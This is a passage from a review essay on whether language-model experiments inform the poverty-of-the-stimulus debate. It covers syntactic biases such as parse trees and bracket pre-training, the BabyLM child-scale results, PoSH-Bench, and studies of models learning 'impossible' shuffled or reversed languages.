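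The Transformer Grammar needed correct trees to do well. When Sartran and colleagues gave every sentence a tree that always branched to the right, the model's syntax score fell to 52.1, well below that of the words-only model. With the correct trees, it beat the 79.7 scored by Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with about 280 times as many parameters. However, the comparison favors the smaller model, because a separate parser gave it candidate trees for the test sentences and Chinchilla had no such help.

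### Trees that only guide training

Models that generate trees are expensive to use for estimating the probability of a sentence, because they have to consider hundreds of trees. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, therefore use trees during training and discard them afterward. While an ordinary transformer learns to predict words, one of its attention heads also learns to match a target computed from the tree:

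target weight of word j = exp(−Dⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−Dₖ)

Dⱼ is the tree distance, in links, from word j to the word the model has to predict next. For "The keys to the cabinet are," the dependency tree from the discussion of probes gives these targets at the point where the model predicts "are":

| Word | Links to "are" | Target weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 2 | 0.19 |
| keys | 1 | 0.52 |
| to | 2 | 0.19 |
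| the | 4 | 0.03 |
| cabinet | 3 | 0.07 |

Training minimizes the usual prediction error plus half the mismatch between these targets and the head's actual weights. The bias is soft because the head can depart from the tree, though this increases the loss, and the other 143 heads are unconstrained.

Training with dependency trees raised the SyntaxGym score from 71.7 to 77.1 and hardly changed perplexity. Targets based on random distances, or on distance counted in words, didn't help. GPT-2, trained on at least 250 times as much text, scored only slightly higher, at 78.4. Transformer Grammars scored 82.5, but Yoshida and colleagues estimate that they take at least 300 times as much computation to run. The tree-trained model's score fell when more attention heads followed the tree or when training penalized mismatches with it more heavily.

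Phrase-structure trees, the kind generative linguists usually draw, helped less than dependency trees and scored 75.8. The smallest gain, to 73.0, came from trees in which every phrase has exactly two parts, as Merge would require. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of how far apart words are in each kind of tree. In a dependency tree "keys" is the word closest to "are," but in a phrase-structure tree "the" and "to" can be just as close. Splitting every phrase in two also puts words much further apart. The result is weak evidence against Merge, especially since a program produced the two-part trees mechanically. But *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) also reports that a model that generates dependency trees did better than models built on phrase structure. The benefit of trees doesn't seem to depend on using the kind favored in mainstream generative theory.

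### Brackets before words

A researcher can also leave the architecture and the English text alone and change what the model learns first. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 on a billion tokens of an artificial language with no meaning, then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. They compared four artificial languages:

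- The nested language is pure recursion, with properly nested brackets as in "( [ ] )".
- In the crossing language, every bracket closes eventually but pairs can overlap, as in "( [ ) ]".
- The repeating language consists of blocks of ten random symbols, each of which occurs twice in a row.
- The random language has no structure.

The crossing language prepared models best for all three human languages, followed by the nested, the repeating and the random one. Mixing just 1 percent of crossing brackets into the nested language also improved the results. Some generative linguists consider recursion, which the nested language represents, the crucial bias behind human language, or even the only one. Recursion helped here, but less than crossing did. One reason may be that language contains many links that cross, such as those between pronouns and the people they refer to. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky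 don't claim that such biases are innate in people, who could also acquire them through earlier learning or from other kinds of thinking.

Michael Hu and colleagues developed the approach in 2025 using a language of interleaved brackets. They reported that their models needed less text to learn and did better on tests of grammar, which they attributed to a grammatical bias that carries over from brackets to sentences. The models had at most a billion parameters and were trained on fewer than two billion tokens of ordinary text.

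Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, repeated the experiment with up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens and found that the data savings persisted. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets averaged 62.3 on ten general tests after 63 billion tokens, while the same model without brackets reached only 62.0 after 84 billion. Bracket training thus reduced the text needed by a quarter and used about 1 percent of the computation. Training for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text gave almost no benefit. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points.

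Further testing did not support the grammatical explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model size and training text on BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs. Only one combination showed a gain larger than its variation during training. Seven showed such a gain in a test of repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. A task with no grammar, in which the model predicts successive states of a simple grid of cells, helped almost as much as brackets. Models may therefore be transferring the skill of finding a particular earlier item, which matching brackets also requires. That would fit the 2023 ranking, in which even plain repetition helped.

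This explanation rests on only a few artificial tasks, and the grammar scores were erratic. In one long run, the model first trained on brackets ended up 15.5 points behind on BLiMP but did better on the general tests. Most configurations had only one training run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the method in several languages, including Albanian, Czech and Finnish, and found that it doesn't always help.

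### A prior in the starting weights

Training a model on brackets exposes it to one artificial language but leaves open which bias it picks up. In 2025, Tom McCoy, who also worked on the question-formation experiments, and Tom Griffiths tried to specify the bias in advance. They started with a Bayesian prior over possible grammars, like the one used to compare phrase and word-order grammars, and transferred it to a neural network as follows.

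1. A program draws a grammar from the prior and generates some sentences from it.
2. The network trains briefly on a few of these sentences, then predicts others from the same language.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights the network *started* with, so that the same brief training would have led to better predictions.
4. The process repeats with many other languages.

The network ends up with starting weights that let it quickly learn the kinds of language the prior favors. It then trains on English like any other network, and enough data can still override the bias. McCoy and Griffiths reported that their network could learn artificial languages from few examples, as a Bayesian program can, and could also learn from real English sentences, which is difficult with such programs.

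In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his coauthor treat the distilled prior as an attempt to give language models a universal grammar, and object that it "does not make LMs much more data efficient." This is a fair objection to the idea that McCoy and Griffiths have explained how children learn so quickly, but a weaker one to inborn priors in general, which Bowers himself defends. A prior over small artificial languages may leave out whatever makes English hard to learn from little data, and a better prior might reduce the data needed by more.

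### Why developers leave trees out

Developers seldom explain what they leave out of their models, so the best evidence comes from researchers who have tried to scale up models that use syntactic trees. In the largest recent test, *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models with a billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of English web text, still only about a ninetieth of the text used to train the small Llama 3.2 model mentioned earlier.

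Such models need a parser. Wang and colleagues used an automatic parser on the whole training text, so this is feasible at their scale. But the parser's mistakes can end up in the model, and they didn't measure how much harm those mistakes do. They also parsed the test questions, and a chatbot would need trees for its users' messages too. A good parser of this kind may not exist for many languages, or for material like computer code. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) has the model infer its own trees, so it doesn't need annotated ones. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds trees to already trained models to avoid expensive retraining.

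How much grammatical structure slows parallel training depends on the design. Sartran and colleagues say that recurrent neural network grammars proved difficult to scale. Each sentence needs its own sequence of stack operations, which makes it hard to process many sentences in parallel. A Transformer Grammar can process a whole passage in parallel, but its attention restrictions prevent it from using some of the fastest software. In an early version of Wang and colleagues' program, small models processed about 62,000 tokens per second with ordinary attention and 38,000 with the restrictions. Bracketed text with ordinary attention avoids this slowdown, but the brackets make the text 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times if each closing bracket appears twice.

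The longer text also makes these models harder to compare with ordinary ones, because each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model on text with two meaningless tokens after each ordinary token. The results for models with a billion parameters were as follows.

| Training text | Average on 11 general tests | BLiMP | SyntaxGym |
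| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words only | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Words and brackets | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Words and brackets, closing brackets doubled | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| Words and dummy tokens | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

On the general tests, dummy tokens did practically as well as the best version with trees, and they require no parser. The trees kept a small advantage in grammar. With half as many parameters and less than a billion tokens of news text, the version with doubled brackets had led the words-only model by 11.4 points on BLiMP. At the larger scale, the lead was 1.3 points. The two experiments also differ in their text and training settings, so scale alone may not explain the smaller lead, but the pattern fits Sutton's essay. A developer with trillions of tokens has little reason to run a parser and train on the longer text.

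Transformer Grammars learned from 40 million words, which is within the range that children hear by about the age of five, and at that scale parse trees greatly improved syntax scores. But children aren't given finished parse trees, and better overall syntax scores may not mean better results on the constructions in dispute. Yang and colleagues found that three built-in biases improved models' grammar in general but did not consistently help on the classic poverty-of-the-stimulus cases.

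## Learning from the amount of language a child hears

Yang and colleagues cite three estimates of how many words children have heard by the age of five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for children growing up in the United States at under 100 million by the start of adolescence.

Developers often keep their training data secret, but Meta reported using as many as 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. In Yang and colleagues' Wikipedia text, 100 million words came to 153 million tokens. At that rate, Llama 3 learned from about 10 trillion words.

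| Amount of language | Words | How many times more Llama 3 had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child by age five, lowest estimate | 6 million | 1,700,000 |
| BabyLM, small track | 10 million | 1,000,000 |
| Child by age five, highest estimate | 60 million | 170,000 |
| BabyLM, main track | 100 million | 100,000 |

A child who heard 60 million words every five years would need over 800,000 years to hear as many words as Llama 3 was trained on. The gap for English alone is somewhat smaller, because Llama 3's training text included dozens of languages and 17 percent of it was computer code.

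Wilcox and colleagues argue that a model trained on far more language than a child hears can't test the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It may have processed many sentences that children almost never hear, and its training text probably includes linguistics textbooks that discuss those sentences. A fair test needs a model that learns from about as much language as a child does.

### The BabyLM challenge

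In 2023, Wilcox and others started BabyLM, an annual competition to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. About 56 percent of the first year's training text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 percent came from sources meant or suitable for children. The tests included BLiMP, which has 67,000 minimal pairs. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers about 90 percent of the time.

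The table gives BLiMP scores for the organizers' best starting model and two winners. The GPT-BERT figures come from Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M, supplied by the organizers, 2023 | 63 | 75 |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 81 | 86 |

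Llama 2, a much larger model trained on a huge amount of text, scored 84. ELC-BERT changes how the layers of a BERT-style network combine their results, and GPT-BERT learns both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. At 10 million words, ELC-BERT's design raised the score 17 points above OPT-125M's, while training OPT-125M on ten times as much text raised its score by only 12 points.

These scores make the winners seem more like child learners than they are. The 2023 winner went through its text hundreds of times, although a later experiment found that most of the benefit came in the first 20 passes. BERT-style models can also use the words on both sides of a blank, while a listener has only the words already heard. When researchers score models from left to right, GPT-BERT loses much of its lead. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that three versions of it scored between 74.6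 and 79.3 this way on the public leaderboard for 2026, compared with 74.7 for a GPT-2 model.

Since 2025 the organizers have allowed at most ten passes over the training data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that changes to the architecture or training objective again produced the best entries. But no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, which averaged up to 63.0 on the language tasks. The best new model averaged 58.4.

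The 2026 BabyLM round has a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* because earlier rounds had used only English training text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score posted for the 2026 round as of early May was 80.75, in the 100-million-word track. That is below the 2024 winner's score, but the limit on passes through the training text makes the two hard to compare.

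### Speech to children, and simple sentences first

If children learn quickly because adults speak to them simply, models might also learn faster from simple speech. The evidence is mixed. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Only about 10 percent of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children.

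Many BabyLM participants sorted the text so that a model would start with simple sentences, an approach called curriculum learning. It was the most popular method in 2023 but produced only marginal gains. In later rounds, orders that people chose gave no consistent benefit, although orders based on a model's own predictions had a substantial effect.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children learn differently, because more realistic text should improve a model that learns as children do. But they also cite a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. The inference is weaker than it looks if those children still learn their language on time, since speech addressed to children may then not be essential for learning grammar. However, studies of children learning English have found that overheard speech helps them little.

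### Which abilities need more text

Across several studies, Bazin and colleagues find that models learn much of what they know about grammar from the first 10 million words. With ten times more text, models do about as well as before in the areas they had already learned, and don't improve significantly in the areas where they were doing badly. Not every ability follows this pattern. In the 2025 round, Charpentier and colleagues compared models' preferred past tenses for invented verbs such as "veed" with people's. BLiMP scores rose throughout training, but the match with people's past tenses didn't improve until the models had processed somewhere between 10 and 50 million words.

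The 2023 results seemed to show that the disputed constructions are no harder than the rest of grammar. Wilcox and colleagues compared average scores on the tests that had come up in debates about the poverty of the stimulus, such as those on islands and filler-gap dependencies, with average scores on the other tests, and found virtually no difference. But BLiMP covers grammar in general, and its creators did not design it to answer this question.

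Another test in that round checked which rule a model follows when its examples fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a." A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one. The 2023 winner scored 0.47, and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Wilcox and colleagues emphasize that nearly all the best models had positive scores, while Bazin and colleagues emphasize that the large majority of entries tended to follow the superficial rule.

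### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench for the disputed constructions. It has 4,500 minimal pairs in nine sets of 500, which cover four phenomena:

- **Questions.** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" results from moving the first auxiliary.
- **Islands.** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" has a gap inside an island.
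- **Binding**, the rules for what a pronoun can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself," the reflexive has to refer to "the girl," so "himself" would be wrong.
- **"Wanna."** English speakers can ask "Who do you want to laugh?" but can't shorten it to "Who do you wanna laugh?", because the gap left by "who" separates "want" from "to." "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine.

The training text came in sizes of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to match estimates of how much language young children hear, and about three quarters of it was transcribed speech. Yang and colleagues removed from one version the sentences that would directly teach two of the rules. For the question rule, they removed questions with a relative clause in the subject, which made up about 0.22 percent of all sentences. For the binding rule, they removed sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns come before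 the reflexive, which made up about 0.07 percent. They checked 1,000 suspicious sentences of each kind by hand and found no remaining examples for questions and six for binding.

They then trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture, LSTMs, and 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it. The table also includes the original GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of text. A model that guessed at random would score 50.

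| Model and training text | Islands | Questions | Binding | "Wanna" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
| LSTM, 10 million words, filtered | 74.7 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| 5-gram, 10 million words, filtered | 58.3 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 77.4 |
| Transformer, 50 million words, filtered | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| Transformer, 100 million words, unfiltered | 81.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
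| GPT-2 | 95.1 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 43.6 |

The transformers' four scores at 10 million words are all significantly above chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn structural regularities from indirect evidence alone, which challenges the claim that learners need innate constraints.

### Whether the scores reflect rules about phrases

With this many test sentences, even 52.8 percent is significantly better than guessing, so significance is easy to reach. The 5-gram model is a more useful baseline because it can't represent phrases. It scores 60.7 on questions, higher than any transformer trained on the child-scale text.

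One of the faulty test questions is "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" The sequence "the boy see" is unusual in English whatever the rule for questions, so a program that counts short sequences could reject the question on that basis. The transformers' 55.7 percent therefore isn't evidence of a structural rule. Their score also fell as the amount of text grew, and at 100 million words it was no longer distinguishable from guessing.

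The "wanna" scores have a similar weakness. "Who do you wanna laugh" is only five words long, so a 5-gram covers all of it, and the 5-gram model did as well as the transformer at 10 million words. Yang and colleagues also excluded sentences with "want to" from the test because "want to" is far more common than "wanna," which would have distorted the comparison. Without those sentences, the test can't show whether a model has learned when "wanna" may replace "want to."

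The transformers' average score on binding rose from 52.8 to 73.1 percent, but that average combines very different results on two sets of sentences. At 100 million words, they scored 91.1 percent on the first set, but many of its sentences are like "The boy said the girl likes herself," where the reflexive matches the nearest noun. The second set includes sentences like "The boy said that the girl who saw the man likes herself," where the nearest noun is the wrong one. Matching the nearest noun gives the right answer for half of the sentence patterns in this set, and the transformers scored 55.1 percent, about what that strategy would produce.

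Islands provide the best evidence that the transformers learned more than short sequences. When trained on 100 million words, they scored 94.3 percent on islands like "after seeing Jack," compared with 80.4 percent for the 5-gram model. On relative clauses, the scores were 65.4 and 36.2 percent. Islands that begin with a question word are less informative because many of the test pairs compare "that" with the much rarer "whether," so a model could prefer the grammatical sentence just because "that" is more common. The tests of fillers and gaps described earlier avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Chi-Yun Chang and others, which used stricter tests and found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the three types of island.

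### Direct examples and Wikipedia

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues compared the filtered text with an unfiltered version and with Wikipedia articles of the same total length. Restoring the direct examples made no consistent difference. On questions, transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.0 percent with the examples and 55.7 percent without them. This result is relevant to the old dispute over how often children hear questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", because these models did not benefit from such questions at their natural frequency.

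Models trained on text resembling children's input did better overall than those trained on Wikipedia, but most of that advantage comes from one word, "wanna." Only 0.011 percent of the sentences in the Wikipedia text contain it, and transformers trained on 10 million words of that text scored 25.6 percent on the test of "wanna." Without that test, the average score at 10 million words is 58.9 percent for the filtered child-scale text and 58.2 for Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues write that the child-scale text was also better for questions, but their table shows the reverse at every training size, with 60.4 percent for Wikipedia and 51.9 for the child-scale text at 100 million words.

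### Comparison with children

Yang and colleagues collected figures for children from earlier experiments. The table sets them beside the transformers' scores.

| | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | Transformer, 100 million words, unfiltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Islands like "after seeing Jack" | 67 (age 3) | 78 (age 4) | 73.5 | 94.3 |
| Relative-clause islands | 55.3 (ages 3–4) | 92.5 (ages 4–5) | 37.4 | 65.4 |
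| Questions | 38 (up to 4 years 7 months) | 80 (from 4 years 7 months) | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Binding | 57.5 (age 4) | 89.4 (age 6) | 52.8 | 73.1 |

They warn that the methods differ too much to compare the scores directly. The children had to produce sentences or act out their meaning, while the models only had to give one of two sentences a higher probability. A model that guesses gets 50 percent, but a child who has to produce a question can get it wrong in many ways, so the younger children's 38 percent doesn't mean they did worse than the models.

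The trends are easier to compare. Children's success with questions roughly doubled between the two age groups, whereas the models did not improve when trained on ten times as much text. On one type of island, the models did at least as well as four-year-olds, so the gap varies by construction.

### Adding biases to a small model

The third experiment tested whether built-in biases would help small transformers trained on 10 million words. Two of the biases came from work described in the previous section: training on brackets before English, and training an attention head to follow parse trees. The third imitates a young child's limited memory. It lowers the attention score of each earlier word by

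distance · 0.6ᵗ

where *t* is the number of the current pass through the text. For a word five positions back, the score drops by 3 in the first pass, which multiplies the word's weight by about 0.05 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. By the tenth pass the drop is only 0.03, and the word keeps 97 percent of its weight. The model therefore concentrates on nearby words at first and gradually takes in more distant ones. This follows a proposal by the psychologist Elissa Newport that a small memory helps children learn, because it keeps them from being distracted by complicated patterns.

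Parse trees helped most on BLiMP and two other general tests of grammar, followed by the memory limit. The differences were smaller and less consistent on PoSH-Bench, where parse trees helped with questions and binding but not with islands, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. Yang and colleagues suggest that learners may need several biases at once, or that other ways of building in the same biases would work better. They tested only one version of each bias, on the smallest amount of text.

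GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 90 percent on all nine sets, from 91.6 on "wanna" to 100 on the easier binding sentences. The researchers tested it differently from the small models, by asking it which of two sentences was grammatical, but the result still rules out the possibility that the test sentences are too confusing. Since GPT-2 also scored 78.7 percent on questions, a transformer seems able to learn these distinctions from text, but not from the amount a child hears.

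### Explaining the gap

An innate grammar would explain why children need so little evidence. It fits the results for questions especially well, because direct examples are rare and the models gained nothing from them. But the experiments show only that particular networks failed. Bazin and colleagues also say that the results neither refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor show that learners need a universal grammar. In the third experiment, a bias toward parse trees helped with two of the disputed phenomena but didn't make the models learn like children, so it doesn't settle the matter. General biases such as the memory limit had equally inconsistent effects.

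Children also see and hear what people are talking about. This probably doesn't fully explain how they learn from so little language, because blind children learn language too. Giving models pictures has also been disappointing so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a collection of text and images released for this purpose, but no entry that year beat the organizers' own image models, and neither did the only entry in 2025. Wilcox and colleagues suspect that current architectures are bad at combining different kinds of input, so these failures are weak evidence about whether sight helps children. BabyLM has focused less on sound. Its models get written text already divided into words, an advantage children don't have.

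Children also learn language through conversation, where they can ask for something, be misunderstood and try again, while most models learn from fixed text. In 2025, BabyLM let participants train small models with feedback from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and a version of Llama graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 model trained on text alone. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports similarly discouraging results for training on dialogue. Grades for stories are a poor imitation of a parent's replies, though, and Futrell and Mahowald regard the lack of interaction as a limitation of current research that later work can remove. In 2026, BabyLM moved both images and interaction into its main tracks.

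The remaining possibility is that children have a better general method of learning. The BabyLM results give this some support, since changing a model's design improved grammar scores more than giving it ten times as much text, without anyone writing in grammatical rules. Part of that improvement came from repetition and from access to later words, which children don't have. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2's architecture and not the BabyLM winners, so their results leave open whether those more efficient designs would also do better on questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?"

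## Whether models can learn languages that humans supposedly cannot

Researchers train networks on child-sized amounts of text to test whether they can learn what children learn. They also test whether networks can learn languages that children can't. If inborn limits restrict the grammars people can acquire, people should be unable to learn some conceivable languages. A network that learns those languages as easily as English lacks whatever restricts human grammars, however good its English is. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay that criticized language models more broadly, Chomsky and two coauthors wrote that such programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility." The only experiment they cited was a 2020 study of recurrent networks.

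### Impossible, implausible and unattested languages

A language is unattested if nobody has found it in use, and the reason may have nothing to do with grammar. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, give the absurd example of an English in which people say every sentence four times. Migration and contact between peoples have also affected which languages exist.

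An implausible language goes against a strong tendency among languages. Languages that put the verb before its object, as English does, overwhelmingly have prepositions, so an English with "the house in" instead of "in the house" would be implausible. No child could acquire an impossible language as a first language. The usual candidates have rules that depend on counting words. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) state in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* that no language has a rule that requires counting past the second position.

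Researchers can observe whether a language is attested, but they have to infer whether it is possible because, as Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical. Ziv and colleagues reserve the word "impossible" for languages that violate inborn biases specific to language, so calling a language impossible in their sense requires taking a side on universal grammar.

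### Unnatural rules taught to adults

The direct evidence about people comes mainly from a few experiments with adults. In 1993 Smith and colleagues taught an invented language, Epun, to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) reports that everyone learned Epun's natural rules, but only the ordinary adults eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing its subject and verb, an unnatural rule that still refers to phrases. Nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word of a sentence. Smith and colleagues concluded that Christopher had only his language faculty to rely on, while the others could also use general reasoning.

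In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented ones. One invented rule formed questions by reversing the whole sentence, and another put the negative marker after the third word. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in grammar, correlated with learning the real rules but not the invented ones.

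Accounts differ on how well people learned the invented rules. Mitchell and Bowers write that the learners mastered both kinds but responded faster on the real ones. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, on its page *Artificial grammar learning*, describes the same study as showing that people could not learn the unnatural language. If Mitchell and Bowers's more detailed account is right, these adults learned a counting rule very similar to one that everybody failed to learn in 1993.

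Both studies tested a handful of rules on adults who already had a first language, so they don't show what a child would do. Nativists can also say that the adults who succeeded solved the unnatural rules like puzzles. But if adults can learn a counting rule by any method, a model that learns one isn't obviously unlike a person. It would differ from people if it learned the counting rule at least as easily as a natural one.

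### Making English unnatural

Researchers make unnatural languages for a network by applying a rule to every sentence of an ordinary text. The table shows the main rules applied to "She cleans the very old kitchen table."

| Language | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | kitchen the cleans table she old very |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all seven-word sentences, another for all eight-word sentences, and so on | old she table very cleans kitchen the |
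| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of three | the she cleans kitchen very old table |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other word, then the rest | she the old table cleans very kitchen |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker R runs backward | she cleans the R table kitchen old very |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence runs backward, including R | table kitchen old very R the cleans she |
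| Counted marker | The verb loses its ending, and S (for "singular") appears four words later | she clean the very old kitchen S table |

The last three need their own baselines, because an extra symbol changes how hard any text is to predict. For the reversals, the baseline has R in the same place but no reversal. For the counted marker, the baseline has S directly after the verb, as in "she clean S the very old kitchen table."

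Mitchell and Bowers retrained the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on about 90 million words of Wikipedia text, altered in three ways. The first alteration partly reversed sentences. The second repeated a random word 23 times after a marker in the sentence before the sentence continued. The third used a fixed code to replace every word after the marker with a different word.

They then tested subject-verb agreement across the marker. In the version with repetition, the network read "The dog," the marker and a run of "bark bark bark," and had to predict "barks" next. It chose the right verb form 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent in ordinary English, 79.3 percent with partial reversal and 75.6 percent with the coded vocabulary. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias toward the kinds of grammar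 found in human languages.

This is weak evidence that the languages are equally easy. The scores for ordinary and repeated text had standard errors of 2.5 and 4.6 points, so a real gap of ten points could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also measured accuracy on one rule at the end of training, and a network can reach the same accuracy on two languages but take much longer to learn one of them.

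### Learning curves

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch on altered versions of the BabyLM text, five times for each language. They measured the model's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences of the same language at intervals during training. A language counts as easier to learn if the model's perplexity falls sooner and stays lower.

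Ordinary English had lower perplexity than every shuffled language throughout. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle in groups of three came closest to it, followed by local shuffles in larger groups, then the fixed shuffles, and finally the random shuffle. The reversed languages were much closer to their baseline, and partial reversal was slightly easier than full reversal. The languages with counted markers hardly differed from their baseline.

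Markers make up a small part of the text, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the marker itself. GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, less well when it came four tokens later, and worst when it came four words later. Counting tokens is probably easier for a model than counting words because its input is divided into tokens.

GPT-2 learned the counting rules, though less well than the rule that puts the marker next to the verb. To see how, the researchers swapped internal activations between a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one, and checked whether the predicted marker changed. In all three versions of the language, the subject's position carried the information about singular or plural up to about the third layer, and the last position before the marker carried it from then on. The model trained on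 the version with the marker next to the verb reached this solution sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

Kallini and colleagues suspect that the bias responsible is a preference for information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling moves such words apart. This preference differs from a bias toward phrases, but neither gives much reason to expect full reversal to be hard to learn, because reversal keeps neighboring words adjacent and phrases intact.

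The type of network may explain part of the disagreement with the 2020 study. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained an LSTM and GPT-2 on reversed English and on a language whose negation depends on whether the number of words in a sentence is odd or even. GPT-2 did worst on reversed English, while the LSTM showed little difference between the languages. They trained each model only once per language, so this is only weak evidence.

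### Random languages and complicated ones

Bowers and Mitchell object that the hard languages in these experiments are hard for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle has no word order to learn. A fixed shuffle is many arbitrary languages, one for each sentence length, and any theory predicts that many languages are harder to learn than one. They put more weight on the languages GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English, including their own partial reversal. They argue that these successes falsify the claim that language models are adequate models of human learning.

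They are right about the random shuffle. Seven different words have 5,040 possible orders, all equally likely after shuffling, so the order alone adds log₂ 5,040, or 12.3 bits, per sentence to even a perfect predictor's loss. That is nearly 1.8 bits per word, in addition to the loss from predicting which words occur. In English, a given set of words usually has only a few sensible orders.

For the other languages, the objection is only partly right. Anybody who knows the rule can undo a fixed shuffle or a reversal, so each altered sentence has the same probability as the English sentence it came from. A perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both languages, so any gap must come from the learner. The rules still differ in complexity. A fixed shuffle requires a separate order for each sentence length, and a model reading from left to right doesn't know the length until the sentence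 ends.

Kallini and Potts, commenting on the same Futrell and Mahowald article, argue that "alignment and misalignment are both valuable." They propose a cycle in which researchers train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and state what each bias would correspond to in people. The researchers then redesign the models to separate the languages better and start again. For example, a transformer has nearly perfect memory for earlier words, and weakening that memory might make it favor local patterns more strongly.

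The pattern of successes and failures could indeed reveal which bias a model is missing, which would make the model useful as a research tool. But Bowers and Mitchell are attacking models as accounts of how people learn, and a present-day model can be wrong as an account even if it is useful as a tool.

### Beyond English

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) extended the learning-curve method to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that every model learned from the same content. Each language was compared with several shuffled versions and a fully reversed one. In 11 languages, the real version had lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every point measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference wasn't significant. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of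 the gaps had shrunk or disappeared by the end of training.

Perplexity did not cleanly separate the real languages from the altered ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with a local shuffle. A simple classifier using perplexity to tell the two groups apart reached an F1 score of 0.75.

Ziv and colleagues found even less separation between real and altered languages. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each, and the real language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Swapping neighboring words made the text harder in eight of the nine languages. But the real language was easier than its full reversal in only two of the nine, and easier than a version with the first and third words of each sentence swapped in only two.

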